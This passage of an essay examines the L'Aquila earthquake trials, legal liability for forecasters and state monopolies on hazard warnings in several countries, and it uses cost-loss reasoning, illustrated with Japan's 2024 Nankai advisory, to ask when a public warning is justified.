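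Jordan's commission had also wanted to separate scientific advice from official decisions. But the supreme court's version of this separation protects advisers best when they leave the public statement to someone else, and in L'Aquila the person who made that statement knew the least about earthquakes.

### Tracing deaths to an interview

The courts had to decide how a few sentences on television can cause a death when the listener decides how to act on them. Italian lawyers call this psychic causation. The defence argued that the concept did not apply to negligence cases, because each resident had freely chosen to stay indoors and that choice broke the chain of causation.

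The prosecution's expert, a cultural anthropologist, offered the theory of social representations. According to this theory, people form their picture of an unfamiliar danger from authoritative sources, and they treat science as the most authoritative. Billi accepted this as a scientific law linking the experts' words to the residents' behaviour.

The appeal court rejected the theory because nobody had validated it. The theory had no known error rate or standard test, and other specialists had not examined it. The reasoning was also circular, because the anthropologist had studied the victims' experience through the testimony of their relatives and friends, and the trial court then used the same testimony to rule out other explanations.

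The appeal judges relied on what Italian law calls a maxim of experience, a generalisation about how people usually behave. They reasoned that people commonly give weight to a public statement by a responsible authority when it seems to have science behind it. That was only a hypothesis about any given victim, so the court then looked for evidence on each one:

- Did the person have an established habit of leaving the building after a tremor?
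- Had the person heard De Bernardinis's statement and found it reassuring?
- Did the statement decide the choice to stay in?
- Would the person still have been outside at 3:32?

The last question matters because someone who went out at 22:48 might well have been back in bed by three.

The court applied this test, convicting De Bernardinis over 13 deaths and acquitting him over the other 16. The supreme court approved the method. It refused to convict anyone merely because a statement was the kind that might mislead people, or to rely on a single victim's story without a general pattern to support it.

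Crispi thinks the case for the conviction is still weak. He doubts that anyone can say what the victims would have done if De Bernardinis had consulted the experts first and then spoken carefully, since a decision to stay indoors on a cold night has many causes.

His doubt is strongest for victims who had no settled habit of going outside after a tremor. If a family had always gone outside, that is decent evidence that it would have done so again. But the evidence came from bereaved relatives, and hindsight and grief can make people remember a broadcast as more decisive than it was.

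Crispi's other objection is about foreseeability. The appeal court accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but held that De Bernardinis should have foreseen the harm because he could not rule out a strong shock. Crispi replies that being unable to rule out an event does not make it foreseeable, and that the court repeated Billi's mistake of putting the risk of an event in place of the event. This objection seems less persuasive. To foresee the harm in talking others out of a precaution, a person needs to know why they take it but not when the danger will come, and everyone in L'Aquila knew why people slept outside.

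Some victims' families had less success in the civil courts, despite the same broadcast. In 2022 a L'Aquila court found victims 30% at fault for some of the deaths. In 2024 an appeal court refused compensation to the families of seven students. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that the judges blamed the deaths on the students' own "incautious conduct" and ordered the families to pay almost €14,000 in costs. According to L'Indipendente (2024), the judges also found no proof that the experts other than De Bernardinis had set out to calm the population. A forecaster can therefore be convicted over a reassurance while the families of other people who believed it get no compensation.

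### Liability in other countries

A 2002 review by Klein and Pielke concluded that US law largely protects federal forecasters from lawsuits. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but not over a "discretionary function", meaning a choice that involves policy judgement, even if the official chose badly. In November 1980 a storm that the National Weather Service had not forecast killed lobster fishermen off New England. A trial judge awarded damages to their families, partly because the government had not repaired a weather buoy. An appeal court overturned the award under this exclusion in *Brown v. United States* (1986).

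The protection weakens when an employee fails to do a simple task that requires no policy judgement, such as passing on a reading. In *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines* (1967), an appeal court held the government liable for a crash because air traffic controllers had not told the crew that visibility had dropped.

Section 955.1 of California's Government Code lets the governor issue an earthquake warning based on a scientifically valid prediction, and it shields the state and its employees from liability for injuries that result from issuing or not issuing one. This immunity also covers gathering and evaluating the evidence beforehand. Because it applies to both false alarms and missed disasters, fear of a lawsuit gives officials no reason to prefer one error to the other.

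Chilean prosecutors charged several officials with negligent homicide after the magnitude 8.8 earthquake of February 2010. Officials had failed to give coastal towns an effective tsunami alert, and some had told the public that no tsunami was coming. The case ended in 2016 with a settlement and no convictions. The probabilities were very different from those in L'Aquila, because a huge earthquake under the sea floor is likely to cause a dangerous tsunami within minutes.

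New Zealand's workplace safety regulator charged GNS Science, the state institute that monitors volcanoes, after the 2019 eruption of Whakaari killed 22 people. GNS pleaded guilty in 2023 to a charge about the safety of helicopter pilots it had hired to fly its staff to the island, and a court fined it NZ$54,000 in 2024. The conviction concerned its duties to people working for it, and no court found that its public volcano alerts were criminally inaccurate.

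### Did the trials change what forecasters say?

Supporters of liability can argue that De Bernardinis would have waited for the experts if he had thought a careless statement could send him to prison. Opponents answer that frightened experts will either keep quiet or exaggerate.

An official's private incentives make exaggeration plausible. Suppose the chance of a disaster this week is 1 in 200. An official who reassures people faces a 1 in 200 chance of prosecution. An official who orders an evacuation faces some embarrassment, because the evacuation will almost certainly prove unnecessary. Officials who fear prosecution more than about 200 times as much as embarrassment will order the evacuation, regardless of the burden on residents.

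Something like this may have happened in Garfagnana, a seismically active part of Tuscany, three months after Billi's verdict. After a week of tremors, the Civil Protection Department warned the mayor of Castelnuovo di Garfagnana at 21:00 on 31 January 2013 that strong shocks were possible, and he tweeted the warning at 22:19. Neighbouring towns followed. Thousands of residents were advised to sleep in their cars or in emergency shelters, and staff evacuated hospitals and care homes, but no earthquake came.

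Franco Gabrielli, then head of the department, called the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokeswoman, Francesca Maffini, said in the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* that scientists who thought a risk lay between zero and 40% would now report 40%, even if they believed it was closer to zero. According to a timeline republished by barganews (2013), the department also stressed the next morning that it was the mayors who had decided to evacuate.

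That suggests, but doesn't establish, that the verdict caused the alarm. Gabrielli and Maffini worked for the department whose former deputy head had just received a six-year sentence, so they had reason to blame the court. People in Garfagnana also remembered 309 deaths, which alone could have made a mayor cautious. Stefano Gresta, president of the national geophysics institute, thought something had gone wrong in how the different levels of government passed on the scientific assessment.

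Residents of Garfagnana had also left their homes on 23 January 1985, 24 years before the L'Aquila earthquake, after the evening television news carried a warning of strong shocks, according to Blitz Quotidiano (2013). No earthquake came then either, and critics accused Civil Protection of causing a false alarm. Italian officials have long had reason to fear blame for both false alarms and false reassurances.

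There is better evidence that legal risk leads forecasters to stay silent. Jordan's commission recommended in 2009 that the public have open access to short-term earthquake probabilities, but in 2023 Italy's forecasts still went only to the Major Risk Commission. Spassiani and colleagues blamed unclear legal responsibilities and explicitly linked the problem to the L'Aquila trial, though they said discussions about publishing the forecasts were under way. Their account comes from people with a stake in the matter, but they are also the people who would have had to take the legal risk.

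The supreme court's 2016 reasoning may have reinforced this caution, because it made private advice safe and public statements risky. The expert who said on television that nobody can predict earthquakes ultimately faced no penalty. His statement was true, but it left out what residents most needed to know, that the danger had risen, perhaps a hundredfold, and was still small. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey agreed with the acquittals but warned seismologists not to take them as a vindication. She told Physics World that a technically correct prediction "is not a good prediction" if people do not use it correctly.

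Domenico Notaro, a criminal lawyer, fears that the ruling also encourages extreme precaution. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, a round table by Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), he credits the court with retreating from an earlier decision on the 1998 Sarno mudslides, which had required officials to assume the most destructive outcome possible. But he argues that officials will still tend towards such precaution if they must answer for any danger that uncertain science cannot rule out. His worry applies more to public officials like De Bernardinis, who have a duty to inform and so cannot simply stay silent, than to the scientists who advise them.

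California's officials had statutory immunity throughout, but they still issued no public advisory during the 2009 earthquake swarm at Bombay Beach, and they published a faulty one in 2016. This record weakens both the claim that liability is the main cause of officials' silence and the claim that removing it is enough to produce good warnings.

The evidence that liability improves care is even weaker. The better ideas about earthquake forecasting that Italy adopted after L'Aquila came from the international commission, which the government convened within weeks of the earthquake. The commission published its recommendations in October 2009, eight months before the indictments, so the trial could not have prompted them. Later officials may have learned from De Bernardinis's conviction to consult experts before speaking, which would be an improvement, but nobody seems to have measured this.

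Floods would be better than earthquakes for studying how prosecution affects warnings. D'Alessandro (2025) counts 185 Italian criminal proceedings over natural disasters, of which 128 concerned floods, 44 landslides and 6 earthquakes. Floods are also frequent enough that a researcher could compare the rate of false alarms before and after a local prosecution, which is hardly possible for earthquakes.

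Maffini also said that scientists were frightened by "the very fact they were put on trial", whatever the verdict. The six who were acquitted waited more than five years between indictment and final judgment, about two of those years under a six-year sentence. A defence that succeeds only in the supreme court does little to reassure an expert deciding whether to speak. A law could do more by settling in advance who must inform the public and protecting honest estimates from the start. It could still allow punishment for an official who invents a scientific finding.

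## Should one official body have the sole right to warn?

A law that makes one body responsible for informing the public can also forbid everyone else to do so. China, Japan, Taiwan and South Africa give official bodies the sole right to issue warnings about some natural hazards. The United States and Greece also have official bodies that issue warnings, but they let other people publish predictions. These monopolies are meant to address real problems, including hoaxes, needless alarm and experts who contradict each other in public, but most of those problems have remedies that silence fewer people.

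### What the laws forbid

| Country and hazard | Who gives official warnings | What others may do |
|---|---|---|
| China, earthquakes | National and provincial governments | Send short-term predictions to the authorities but not to the public |
| Japan, weather, floods, tsunamis and volcanoes | Japan Meteorological Agency | Publish forecasts with a licence, but not warnings |
| Taiwan, weather and earthquakes | Central Weather Administration | Publish ordinary weather forecasts with a permit |
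| South Africa, severe weather | South African Weather Service | Forecast ordinary weather |
| Greece, earthquakes | The government, on a committee's advice | Publish predictions without review |
| United States, earthquakes | Director of the US Geological Survey | Publish predictions without review |

Article 6 of the Chinese State Council's 1998 regulations on earthquake prediction (*地震预报管理条例*) requires anyone who makes a prediction to report it in writing to the earthquake authorities and forbids them to spread it to the public. No one may send a prediction abroad, except in academic exchanges about trends a year or more ahead. The earthquake law, as revised in 2008, also lets scientists publish research on these longer-term trends. Jordan and colleagues explain that the regulations were meant to strengthen the role of experts and limit the harm to society from unscientific predictions.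 Du and Yu (2020) summarise a similar rule for weather, which allows no organisation or individual other than the official weather service to issue public forecasts or severe weather warnings.

The Chinese ban applies even to predictions that come true. According to the South China Morning Post's *Yunnan authorities say accurate earthquake forecast broke law*, someone using an alias predicted a magnitude 5.0 earthquake in Yunnan province within 72 hours. One struck three days later, destroying 493 houses and injuring 14 people. A spokesman for the provincial earthquake administration said any private prediction broke the law. The success was weak evidence that the blogger could predict earthquakes. If a province has three such earthquakes a year, about one in 40 random 72-hour guesses will come true by chance.

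Japan allows private forecasts but not private warnings. Article 23 of Japanese Law Translation's *Meteorological Service Act* (1952), which includes amendments made in 2025, begins, "Any person other than the Japan Meteorological Agency must not give warnings". The act defines a warning as "a forecast which is made to warn that a serious disaster may occur". A licensed company may forecast heavy rain, but risks a fine of up to 500,000 yen if it tells the public that the rain may cause a disaster. A company that forecasts eruptions, tsunamis or floods may give its forecasts only to customers who have heard an explanation of their limits, and must keep them from everyone else. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *気象業務法施行規則の一部改正に関する説明会* (2026), a briefing on the new rules, describes tighter controls on foreign forecasters from late May 2026 and a new power to publish offenders' names.

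The Japanese ban has a large gap, because for earthquakes it covers only the shaking from a fault that has already moved. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *気象業務法の一部を改正する法律案要綱*, an outline of the bill that brought earthquakes into the system, states this limit. Only the agency may issue the alert that arrives seconds before the shaking, but anyone may predict an earthquake for next month. In 2025 many people in East Asia came to believe that a Japanese comic book had foretold a disaster for 5 July. Airlines cut flights from Hong Kong, and the agency's head publicly called the prediction a hoax before the day passed without a disaster.

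In the United States, the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster relief, requires the president to ensure that agencies are "prepared to issue warnings of disasters to State and local officials". The director of the Geological Survey has this duty for geological hazards. The national council that advises the director may recommend issuing an official prediction or publicly rejecting someone else's, and it must keep a record of the predictions it evaluates. In January 1981 the council heard from Brian Brady, a US government physicist who expected enormous earthquakes off Peru that summer. It rejected his prediction, and the earthquakes did not come.

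But an official body needs to respond quickly. In 1990 Iben Browning, a business consultant, predicted a 50% chance of a large earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December. Seismologists thought the prediction too weak to deserve an answer and mostly ignored it for months. By the time a working group of experts publicly rejected it in October, it was already famous, and schools in several states closed on the day. No earthquake came. The council was also dormant for about ten years from the mid-1990s.

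### When a politician makes the announcement

Japan once had a separate warning scheme for a single earthquake. In 1976 scientists heard a report that a magnitude 8 earthquake might strike at any time off the coast of the Tokai region, between Tokyo and Nagoya. A 1978 law led the Meteorological Agency to watch for signs that the fault was starting to slip. Article 11-2 of the weather law still obliges the agency's head to report any such danger to the prime minister immediately. Under the scheme, the prime minister would then announce the warning.

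Under this arrangement, the person who announced the warning could also order action, but had to make a yes-or-no decision based on doubtful science, with the country's main industrial region at stake. Jordan and colleagues report that the agency added two milder stages in 2001 at the request of local governments. The scheme never produced a warning. In 2017 the government accepted that nobody could predict the earthquake reliably enough, and the agency began issuing graded information about the whole Nankai Trough, the longer fault zone that includes the Tokai section. In August 2024 it announced for the first time that the chance of a great earthquake was several times higher than usual, though still below 1% for the week.

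Russia kept most scientific advice inside government. Scientists there sent the national expert council medium-term forecasts before two large earthquakes, in Kamchatka in 1997 and the Kuril Islands in 2006. The emergencies ministry took some precautions, including training soldiers, without alarming anyone. Jordan and colleagues note that the Russian Academy of Sciences listed both predictions among its main achievements. But one forecast covered a square 660 kilometres across, and another came 49 months before the earthquake. Keeping advice private prevents false public alarms, but it also makes the quality of the advice hard for the public to judge. The Russian commissions that assessed possible signs of earthquakes seldom released their findings, so outsiders could not count the failures.

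### How two bans work in practice

Taiwan has the clearest record of enforcement. A 2015 amendment to its Meteorological Act (Presidential Office, *氣象法修正第十八條、第十九條及第二十四條條文*) sets fines of NT$200,000 to NT$1 million for anyone who publishes an earthquake forecast, or any unofficial warning, and refuses an order to stop. From 2016 to 2020, the weather agency received 266 complaints about suspected offences, 149 of them about earthquakes, according to Taipei Times (2021). It fined one person, Dyson Lin, who had claimed that a bigger earthquake would follow the magnitude 6 earthquake that killed 17 people in Hualien in February 2018. Lin repeatedly ignored requests to explain himself, and the agency imposed the minimum fine, then about US$7,000. He was the first person it had fined since the act took effect in 1984.

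An official said almost everyone else corrected the problem as soon as the agency contacted them, so the ban gives the agency leverage. But the ban didn't stop people from making predictions. Complaints rose to 127 in 2018, when people were most anxious about earthquakes and so most likely to listen. The ban also restricted serious forecasters. Peng Chi-ming, who ran a weather company and later became Taiwan's environment minister, took down a chart forecasting extremely heavy rain after the agency warned him.

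Taiwanese law gives one agency the sole right to issue earthquake forecasts, but its head said in 2026 that it monitors earthquakes and does not forecast them, so the public gets no forecasts. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the agency also wanted to control the wording of news reports. A draft amendment of March 2026 would require news outlets to use official terms in headlines and reports, with repeated fines of up to NT$500,000 for exaggerated reports that they fail to correct.

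South Africa started with a broader ban and retreated. Section 4(3) of its 2001 act, in the text Polity published, gave the Weather Service the sole right to issue severe weather warnings so that there would be "a single authoritative voice", but the act set no penalty. A later bill proposed up to ten years in prison or a fine of R10 million for issuing a severe weather or pollution warning without written permission, according to Politicsweb's *Weather Service Act Amendment*. SAWDIS's *Weather bill clause could ban weather warnings* (2012) reported that Peter Lukey, a senior environment official, conceded to a parliamentary committee that the draft was "criminalising the actual act of issuing a warning". Lieberman accepted in *Stormy skies for weather amendment bill* that false alarms can be costly, but argued that the government would do better to build trust in its own information than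 to ban competing predictions.

IOL's *Weather bill changes passed* reports that all parties in the National Assembly supported the revised version. It became law in 2013. The Parliament of South Africa's *South African Weather Service Amendment Bill* (2013) makes it a crime to publish a severe weather warning that the speaker knows, or ought to know, is false or misleading, or one that the speaker ought to know may lead to "undue" evacuation, alarm or economic loss. A first offence carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to R5 million, or both.

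The rule about undue alarm could punish an honest forecast of a small probability. If someone accurately announced a 2% chance of a destructive flood and a village evacuated, a court would have to decide whether the alarm was undue, probably after no flood had come. The Weather Service and its staff, by contrast, are not liable for damage they cause in good faith. The legislation also defines a severe weather warning as an alert issued by the Weather Service, so on a literal reading an outsider's warning could not break the rule. A court would presumably reject that reading, since the memorandum attached to the bill says its purpose was to enforce the monopoly.

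### Would a ban have helped in Greece or Guadeloupe?

Greece is the best example of what a ban might prevent. From the 1980s, a group led by the physicist Panayiotis Varotsos claimed that its method, known as VAN, detected electrical signals in the ground before earthquakes. By 1999 the group had sent hundreds of predictions to Greek agencies and to scientists in Greece and abroad, and the media had published many of them. Other seismologists disputed the method, and Jordan and colleagues say the predictions caused considerable public concern.

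In 1992 the Greek government set up a permanent committee to evaluate predictions. By 2011 the committee had sometimes recommended closer monitoring or updated emergency plans, but it had never favoured announcing a prediction to the public. It met to evaluate a prediction only if someone officially submitted it, so people could hear an alarming claim on television and never hear an official assessment of it.

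In January 2008 the committee received a prediction, already published in a scientific journal, that an earthquake of about magnitude 7 might strike near the Ionian islands of Zakynthos and Cephalonia by the end of that year. The committee consulted an outside expert and judged the prediction too uncertain to be useful, but the publicity worried the islanders for a long time. No earthquake above magnitude 6 had struck there by the end of 2010. To prevent that worry, a ban would have had to cover academic journals. Even China's law would probably have allowed the article, since it lets scientists publish research on earthquake trends a year or two ahead.

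The dispute over La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, was more damaging because it divided the government's own experts. The volcano began throwing out steam and ash in July 1976. Robert Brousse, a volcanologist, reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant that magma was rising. Claude Allègre, the new director of the Paris institute that monitored the volcano, also thought the danger was serious. Haroun Tazieff, who headed volcanology at the same institute, insisted that the explosions came from heated groundwater and did not threaten the towns. The French authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people in August and kept most of them away for over three months. No major eruption followed, and further tests did not support Brousse's report of fresh glass.

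Although people often cite this quarrel as a reason for scientists to speak with one voice, a law against unofficial warnings would have made little difference, because both sides were official. A rule that only the institute's director could speak would have silenced Tazieff, who turned out to be right. The evacuation may still have been justified. Mount Pelée, on nearby Martinique, had killed about 28,000 people in 1902, and predictions that a volcano will not erupt catastrophically are usually right. The government needed a way to combine its experts' judgements into a probability and to check the glass quickly.

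Three years later, scientists from several institutions faced an eruption on St Vincent, also in the Caribbean. Richard Fiske, a volcanologist who compared the two crises in 1984, thought they handled the press much better than scientists had in the first, partly because they agreed to coordinate their public statements. In 1999 the international association of volcanologists published guidelines that encourage scientists in a crisis to work as a team and present a common message. Such a rule binds people who have agreed to advise the government and leaves outsiders free to object.

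### How people respond to conflicting forecasts

In an experiment that Su, Burgeno and Joslyn published in 2021, participants read snow forecasts from several sources and decided whether to close schools. Disagreement among the forecasts did not significantly reduce trust in them, although inaccuracy did. Participants seemed to combine the forecasts into their own estimate. They took disagreement as a sign of uncertainty and made more cautious decisions. In an earlier study by Burgeno and Joslyn, forecasts that changed from one day to the next reduced trust, but less than inaccuracy did.

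These results count against the idea that people stop listening when forecasters disagree, but they don't show what happens in an emergency. Snow is familiar, the participants risked nothing, and no forecaster in the experiment accused another of incompetence. Extra caution may also be harmful if the precaution is an evacuation rather than a day off school.

Research on disasters gives some support to each side. The sociologist Mileti and the geographer Sorensen reviewed a large body of it in 1990 and found that people are more likely to believe and act on a warning when the messages they hear are consistent. They also found that people usually look for confirmation from other sources before acting, and that panic is rare. Giving one body the sole right to warn can prevent contradictory messages, but it also prevents independent confirmation, because broadcasters repeating an agency's statement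 add less than a second team that has examined the evidence and agrees.

I would be a mistake to read much into the size of the reaction to any one prediction.

### What can go wrong with one voice

Governments sometimes use control over warnings to suppress true ones. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told fellow doctors in a private chat that several patients had what looked like SARS. Police reprimanded him four days later for spreading false statements. The illness was Covid-19. In late January China's supreme court published a commentary suggesting that the public might have been better off believing the rumour. The police withdrew the reprimand in March, after Li had died of the disease. His case also counts against bans limited to false information, if officials can decide what is false before anyone has investigated. China's legislature later proposed to forbid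 people to "fabricate or spread false information about emergencies". Dang's *China's emergency law amendment may curb media reporting on disasters and accidents* reports that experts feared new limits on reporting disasters.

Politicians can also pressure an official body that does not have the sole right to warn. In September 2019 President Donald Trump wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama. The National Weather Service's Birmingham office promptly told residents they were safe. Five days later the Weather Service's parent agency issued an unsigned statement criticising the office. An investigation later found that the agency's acting head had broken its scientific integrity policy. Throughout, private forecasters and journalists could say that the Birmingham office was right.

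Under South Africa's 2013 law, the Weather Service may not issue an air pollution warning until it has informed the environment minister, handed over the relevant information and given the minister a reasonable opportunity to consult others. The law sets no time limit. The consultation may improve coordination, but it also lets the minister delay a warning that nobody else has clear permission to give.

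A single body can make honest mistakes too. Three minutes after the March 2011 earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency forecast a 3-metre tsunami for the Iwate coast because it had at first greatly underestimated the earthquake's magnitude. The waves there exceeded 10 metres in many places. The agency raised its forecast within half an hour, but some people had lost power or were already relying on the first figure. The mistake is a weak argument against the monopoly, since a private forecaster probably wouldn't have done better in three minutes. Outsiders can be useful when there is more time. In 2016 a newspaper discovered that California's emergency agency had misstated the earthquake forecast for Bombay Beach, which the Geological Survey had already published correctly.

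If one body misses one disaster in ten, and a second body with independent judgement also misses one in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. But having two bodies also produces more false alarms, and official reviewers often share data and assumptions, so they make the same errors. In 1985 both the national and the Californian councils endorsed a forecast that a magnitude 6 earthquake would almost certainly strike Parkfield, California, before 1993, but it struck in 2004. In China, seismologists using the same empirical approach predicted the Haicheng earthquake in 1975 but failed to predict the Tangshan earthquake in 1976, which killed 242,000 people. Zou and Zhang concluded from China's record, in *地震预报的社会影响及发布预报的对策*, that the scientific quality of predictions matters more to their social benefit than the system for releasing them.

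False reassurance from a dominant source can damage trust for decades. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the French agriculture ministry announced that France was too far away to have received any fallout. Measurements soon showed that fallout had reached the country. Citizens founded their own radiation laboratory that year, and many French people still cite the episode as a reason to distrust official statements about nuclear risk.

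### Which benefits need a ban?

A protected label is enough to let people know whether a warning is official. A US federal statute makes it a crime to publish a weather forecast that falsely claims to come from a government agency, punishable by a fine, up to 90 days in prison, or both. Anyone may still publish a forecast under their own name. South Africa's law likewise forbids people to impersonate Weather Service staff or imitate its branding in order to deceive, and these bans would work just as well without the Weather Service's monopoly on warnings.

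The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather, encourages governments to treat their national weather service as the single authoritative voice on weather warnings. It also keeps a register of the bodies each country has authorised to issue alerts, so that broadcasters and phone companies can tell which alerts are genuine. A government can follow this guidance without punishing anyone else for speaking.

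A government can get an official warning to everyone without silencing others. Japan's public broadcaster must broadcast the Meteorological Agency's warnings immediately, and licensed private forecasters must try to pass relevant ones to their customers. In Taiwan, a permit holder who forecasts dangerous weather must show the official warning or forecast alongside their own. Taiwan's rule is especially useful because it lets people compare the two.

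To counter rumours, Jordan and colleagues recommend regular official statements, which get people used to changing probabilities and leave less room for speculation. Deliberate hoaxes may need a criminal penalty, but an offence limited to knowingly false statements would be enough, and it would not have applied to Li, who believed what he wrote.

That leaves people who sincerely believe in a worthless prediction, such as Lin in Taiwan. Only a ban lets the state order them to stop, and free-speech law would make a ban difficult in many countries. The case for a ban is strongest for tsunamis and earthquake shaking, where people have minutes or seconds to act, cannot compare sources and depend on instruments that the official agency runs. It is much weaker when the danger develops over weeks, outsiders hold some of the evidence and the government has reasons to play it down. In those cases,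 a quick public assessment of the unofficial warning would give people more useful information than an order to delete it.

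## How likely must a disaster be before the public is warned?

Whoever is authorized to warn the public must still decide when a small probability is worth acting on. Weather forecasters and economists decide this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs $C$ whether or not the disaster comes, and prevents a loss of $L$ if it does come. The probability of the disaster is $P$. Taking the precaution costs $C$ for certain. Going without it usually costs nothing and occasionally costs $L$, which averages $P \times L$. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

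$$PL > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad P > \frac{C}{L}$$

The fraction $C/L$ is the cost-loss ratio. $L$ includes only the losses the precaution would prevent. An evacuation saves people but not their houses, so $L$ excludes the houses.

In an invented example, a town of 10,000 people has a 0.5% chance of a destructive earthquake in the coming week. The earthquake would kill 100 residents. Evacuating the town for the week would cost $1,000 a person, and officials value each death prevented at $5 million. They are considering three precautions.

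| Precaution | Cost | Deaths prevented if the earthquake comes | Loss prevented | Cost-loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone to secure furniture and check exits | $50,000 | 5 | $25 million | 0.2% |
| Evacuate the 1,000 people in the weakest buildings | $1 million | 25 | $125 million | 0.8% |
| Evacuate the whole town | $10 million | 100 | $500 million | 2% |

If the chance of an earthquake is 0.5%, the officials should send the message but evacuate nobody. At 1%, they should also evacuate the weakest buildings, and at 3% they should evacuate everyone. How likely an earthquake or any other hazard must be to justify a warning depends on what officials would tell people to do.

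Jordan and colleagues found in 2011 that no formal method existed for choosing protective measures based on earthquake probabilities. They recommended that officials set probability thresholds for measures of differing impact and support those thresholds with cost-benefit analysis.

The rule also separates the authority to estimate probabilities from the authority to value outcomes. A seismologist can estimate $P$, but has no special standing to decide how bad a week away from home is for a family or what a life is worth.

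The cost of leaving differs from person to person. Each resident of the invented town has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an earthquake that week, which is an expected loss of $250 at the value the officials place on a life. That is less than the $1,000 cost of leaving, but someone who could stay with a sister in the next town for the price of a bus ticket would be right to go. Publishing the probability helps such people even when ordering an evacuation would be a mistake.

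### Would evacuating L'Aquila have been worth it?

van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *Are short-term evacuations warranted?*, applied this reasoning to L'Aquila. They compared the risk to residents during the swarm with the cost of moving them out. Gulia and colleagues (2016) summarise the result: the foreshocks had significantly raised the daily probability of a large earthquake, but not enough to justify evacuating even the vulnerable buildings.

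The result does not excuse the reassurance that De Bernardinis gave on television. Families who followed the custom of going outdoors after a strong tremor had to spend a cold night outside, and such a small precaution can be worthwhile at a probability far too low to justify evacuating a city. Officials could reasonably have decided against an evacuation without discouraging the custom.

### Where the rule runs into trouble

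The answer can depend heavily on prices that people dispute. If the officials in the example valued a life at $20 million instead of $5 million, the threshold for evacuating the whole town would fall from 2% to 0.5%, and evacuating it would be exactly as good as not evacuating it. Other losses, such as the distress of spending weeks in a tent, have no accepted price.

Uncertainty about $P$ matters only when the range includes a threshold. In 2016 California's council put the chance of a large earthquake near Bombay Beach at 0.03% to 1%. In the invented town, that range would rule out a full evacuation but leave the other two decisions open. Officials could average the range, but they would first have to decide how much weight to give each figure. Choosing those weights is likely to be much harder for AI, which has no catalogue of past catastrophes.

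The rule also minimises the average loss over many decisions. That suits a highways department that salts roads every winter, but a town that loses everything once cannot make up for it in later years. People may reasonably pay more than the rule suggests to avoid an irreversible loss. If better information will arrive tomorrow, officials also have a reason to choose precautions they can cancel.

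Finally, the people who decide may not bear all the consequences of their decision. Suppose an AI company would bear the full cost of pausing a model but only a hundredth of the harm from a catastrophe. Counting only its own losses, the company would find a pause worthwhile only at a probability 100 times higher than the one that would justify it for society. A government agency can have the opposite bias, since it doesn't lose money when people cancel hotel bookings because of its warnings.

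### When the loss is extinction

Some people warn that AI could end humanity. If the loss $L$ is infinite, $C/L$ is zero for any finite cost $C$, so any probability above zero justifies any finite expense. The rule then gives the same result for a danger of 1 in 10 as for one of 1 in a trillion.

Treating extinction as an infinite loss also makes it impossible to choose between precautions by comparing their expected benefits. Halting AI research might prevent extinction by AI, while continuing it might produce a defence against an engineered plague. Both options have an infinite expected benefit, and the difference between two infinities is undefined.

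Giving $L$ a finite value avoids this problem. Valuing eight billion lives at $5 million each gives a total of $40 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual output. A $1 trillion precaution that removed the whole risk would then be worth taking if the probability of disaster were above 1 in 40,000. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 1 in 4,000.

But someone who also counts a thousand future people for every person now alive would lower the first threshold to about 1 in 40 million. No evidence could distinguish such a probability from zero, so the decision would depend almost entirely on a philosophical view about future people.

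The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009, in work on climate change, that the expected loss from a disaster can be infinite even when every possible loss is finite. This happens if the probability of an outcome falls too slowly as its severity rises. The answer then depends on where the analyst caps the loss.

One alternative is to compare actions by how much each reduces the probability of extinction for a given cost, without assigning extinction a monetary value. This requires estimating how much each action would change the probability, which may be even harder than estimating the probability itself.

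A public statement takes few resources, so the rule would justify one at almost any probability if extinction is at stake. The main argument against warning so readily is that people might stop listening. Japan's government and the world's asteroid observers have both agreed on thresholds in advance to try to avoid constant or improvised warnings.

### Japan's megaquake advisories

After Japan gave up trying to predict the Tokai earthquake, it adopted a fixed rule for issuing cautions about the whole Nankai Trough. According to Toda, Stein and Sevilgen, officials issue a caution after any earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more inside the zone that a magnitude 9.1 earthquake might rupture. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu met that condition on 8 August 2024.

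Worldwide, roughly one in a few hundred earthquakes of that size leads to one of magnitude 8 or more within a week. The usual weekly chance at Nankai is lower. Officials put the probability of a megaquake there at 60% to 90% or higher over 30 years, according to South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026). At a constant rate, that is about 0.06% to 0.15% a week.

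Naoshi Hirata, who chaired the expert panel, told people in the affected areas to review their evacuation procedures and stay vigilant for a week. CGTN (2024) reported that high-speed trains slowed down and that shoppers caused shortages of water and other supplies. In Kochi prefecture, at least 9,400 people cancelled hotel bookings for 9 to 18 August, according to a hotel union quoted by TerraDaily. The prime minister cancelled a trip to Central Asia. No megaquake had occurred by the time the government lifted the call for special precautions on 15 August.

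A rough calculation can help judge whether the advisory was worthwhile. ABC News' *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion* reports that the government's worst-case estimate for a Nankai earthquake, made in 2013 and still current at the time, was 323,000 deaths. Suppose the advisory would have saved 1% of those people by getting them to plan a route uphill. If the earthquake that prompted the advisory had added 0.3 percentage points to the week's risk, the advisory saved about ten lives on average, worth $50 million at the value per life used above.

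That overstates the benefit in one way, because most megaquakes would kill fewer people than the worst case. But if the advisory would have saved 10% of the victims, the benefit would be $500 million. The costs are also uncertain, since some of the tourists who cancelled will have spent their money elsewhere.

The fixed trigger allowed a quick decision but left out local knowledge. In *Japan's magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning* (2024), Toda and his colleagues pointed out that earthquakes of about magnitude 7 strike that part of the trough about every 30 years, probably without setting off megaquakes. They thought the magnitude 7.1 shock was likely too far from the area that ruptured in past megaquakes to bring another one significantly closer.

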